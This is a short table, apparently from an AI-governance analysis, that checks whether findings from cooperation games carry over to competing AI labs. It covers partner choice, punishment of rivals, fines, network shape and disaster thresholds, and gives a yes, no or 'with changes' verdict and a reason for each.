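| Choosing partners supports cooperation | With changes | Labs can stop sharing with a careless rival but still have to compete with it |
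| Punishment by rivals raises contributions | With changes | Labs can retaliate more easily than students could |
| A fund that fines non-payers can last | With changes | A government would probably have to start it and keep it honest |
| Having few neighbours protects cooperators | No | Labs are too few and can copy any rival |
| Unequal networks make a race safer | No | The labs all compete with one another, and their gains from racing don't add up across rivals |
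| Carelessness becomes a problem above a particular disaster probability | No | Nobody has measured the payoffs or the probability |
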